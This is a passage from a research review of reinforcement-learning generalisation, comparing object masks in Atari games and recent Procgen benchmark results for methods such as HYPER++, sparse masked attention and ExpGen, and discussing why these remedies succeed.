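| River Raid: straight river | 6,689 | 2,904 | 2,705 | 2,932 | |

Object masks almost eliminated the drop against the lazy opponent, but this is not strong support for the shortcut view, because the opponent's paddle is an object and the mask leaves it visible. Pong's background is also nearly plain, so hiding it removes very little. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the mask, together with the network's focus on small areas, encourages the agent to follow the ball near its own paddle. That may be right, but the agents that saw the whole screen used the same kind of network.

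Each result in the table also comes from only three agents. The scores for binary masks and planes against the lazy opponent ranged from about −2 to 20. The remedy worked in Pong, but it is still unclear why.

In River Raid, the masks hide the river banks, which the player has to avoid, yet agents with masks scored as well as agents that saw the whole screen. The river follows the same course in every game, so the agents with masks had probably learned where the banks were. When the experimenters straightened the river, agents that saw the whole screen lost about 15% of their score, and agents with masks lost almost two-thirds.

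The same thing probably happened in Ms. Pac-Man, where the masks hide the walls of the maze. Agents with planes scored more than twice as much as agents that could see the walls. In the earlier study by Delfosse and colleagues, agents with a similar input lost most of their score in a different maze. Hiding the background removes some shortcuts, but it also encourages memorisation if the background contains something the agent needs.

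Masks worked well against changes in colour and appearance but much less well against changes in how the game behaves. In Freeway, for example, agents using masks still performed much worse when the cars moved differently.

### Procgen scores in late 2026

Two recent methods give an idea of current scores on all 16 Procgen games. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Lang and colleagues, 2025) introduced HYPER++, a PPO agent whose last layers use a curved geometry that suits branching possibilities. On new levels, it reached a normalised score of 0.40, where 1 is the best possible. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stabilised a relative of DQN, which reached 0.39, against 0.27 for PPO. Both methods' scores are interquartile means, which leave out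 the top and bottom quarters of the results.

The higher score of 0.674 in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* came from agents that saw images at a higher resolution than the standard 64 by 64 pixels. Agents are still far from mastering new levels by any of these figures.

The next table gives raw scores on new levels, all after 25 million steps of training on 200 easy levels. The last column shows a strong result from an earlier method.

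| Game | No visual input | PPO (Klein) | PPO (Horsch) | HYPER++ | Sparse masked attention | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 1 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 20.0 | 21.6 | 23.1 (DCPG) |
| Dodgeball | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 11.0 | 13.3 (EDE) |
| StarPilot | 2.5 | 30.4 | 42.6 | 42.5 | 46.4 | 49.6 (EDE) |
| CoinRun | 5 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 (ExpGen) |
| Maze | 5 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 8.3 (ExpGen) |
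| Heist | 3.5 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 7.4 (ExpGen) |

In each of these games, a method from 2022 or 2023 matches or comes close to the newer ones, and often beats them, but no single method leads in all of them.

Small differences between studies mean little, because the scores of their ordinary PPO agents differ so much. In StarPilot, PPO scored 30.4 in one study and 42.6 in the other, and the second score is about equal to HYPER++'s. In Maze, Klein and colleagues' PPO agents did better on new levels than sparse masked attention did in the other study. Klein and colleagues also struggled to reproduce the results of an earlier agent with the same curved geometry. They blame missing random seeds in its published code, as well as differences in software and in how the mathematics was implemented.

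Test procedures vary as well. Klein and colleagues ran one final test on 100 parallel copies of each game, Horsch and colleagues used 100 levels left out of training, and Trumpp and colleagues played 2,500 episodes. In hard mode, Trumpp and colleagues trained on 1,000 levels for 100 million steps instead of the usual 500 levels for 200 million. Liu and colleagues mixed easy and hard levels, so their scores come from a different test. The studies are similar enough to show large effects, such as the jump in BigFish, but not to rank methods whose scores differ by only a few points.

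Maze and Heist are the clearest cases where the newer methods do poorly. Chen and colleagues also list Chaser as difficult, and they attribute poor results in all three games to rare rewards, which make it hard to explore and plan. But Chaser evidently isn't difficult for every method, since sparse masked attention scored 8.7 there out of a possible 13. Rare rewards don't explain the poor results in Maze very well. Agents with sparse masked attention solved 98% of their training mazes, so they found the reward easily enough, but they solved only 54% of new ones, barely more than an agent without visual input.

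### When a remedy works for another reason

The remedies' results are most consistent in BigFish and Dodgeball. EDE explores more, DCPG trains the critic differently, sparse masked attention ignores most of the screen, HYPER++ changes the geometry of the agent's representations, and the method by Chen and colleagues keeps value estimates from growing out of control. These rationales have little in common, yet all five methods made large gains in BigFish, and most did in Dodgeball too.

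A simpler explanation is that standard PPO plays these games badly even on its training levels. In the two recent studies, it scored 7.8 and 9.7 out of a possible 40 on its BigFish training levels. If so, anything that helps an agent learn the game will also raise its score on new levels, whether or not it addresses memorisation or poor features.

The curved geometry that motivated HYPER++ may help a little, but most of the method's score doesn't depend on it. Klein and colleagues gave an agent with ordinary geometry the same stabilising changes, and it scored 0.35, against 0.40 for the full method. When they kept the curved geometry but removed the step that limits the size of the features, the agent failed to learn at all.

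Games in which PPO already masters its training levels are a better test of generalisation. In Maze, Horsch and colleagues' ordinary network scored 9.3 on training levels and 4.7 on new ones, so learning the training levels faster could hardly help. Remedies that try to improve features or stabilise training have helped little in Maze, while ExpGen, which explores when its policies disagree, has done much better. This suggests that an agent in a new maze needs a way to recover from mistakes more than cleaner features, although it doesn't show why the agent makes them.

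The moved coin is a harder problem for all these methods to fix, because shifting the picture, adding noise to the features or hiding the background still leaves the coin next to the wall in every training level. Moving the coin in a few of those levels did help.

Researchers could separate the causes by combining remedies that should act on different ones. In Heist, for example, they could add sparse masked attention to the policies in ExpGen and compare the result with each method alone and with neither. If poor features and a lack of search cause separate failures, the combination should beat either method alone. If the combination did no better than ExpGen alone, the two methods would probably be fixing the same failures. There is a precedent for this second outcome in CoinRun, where combined precautions did little better than single ones.
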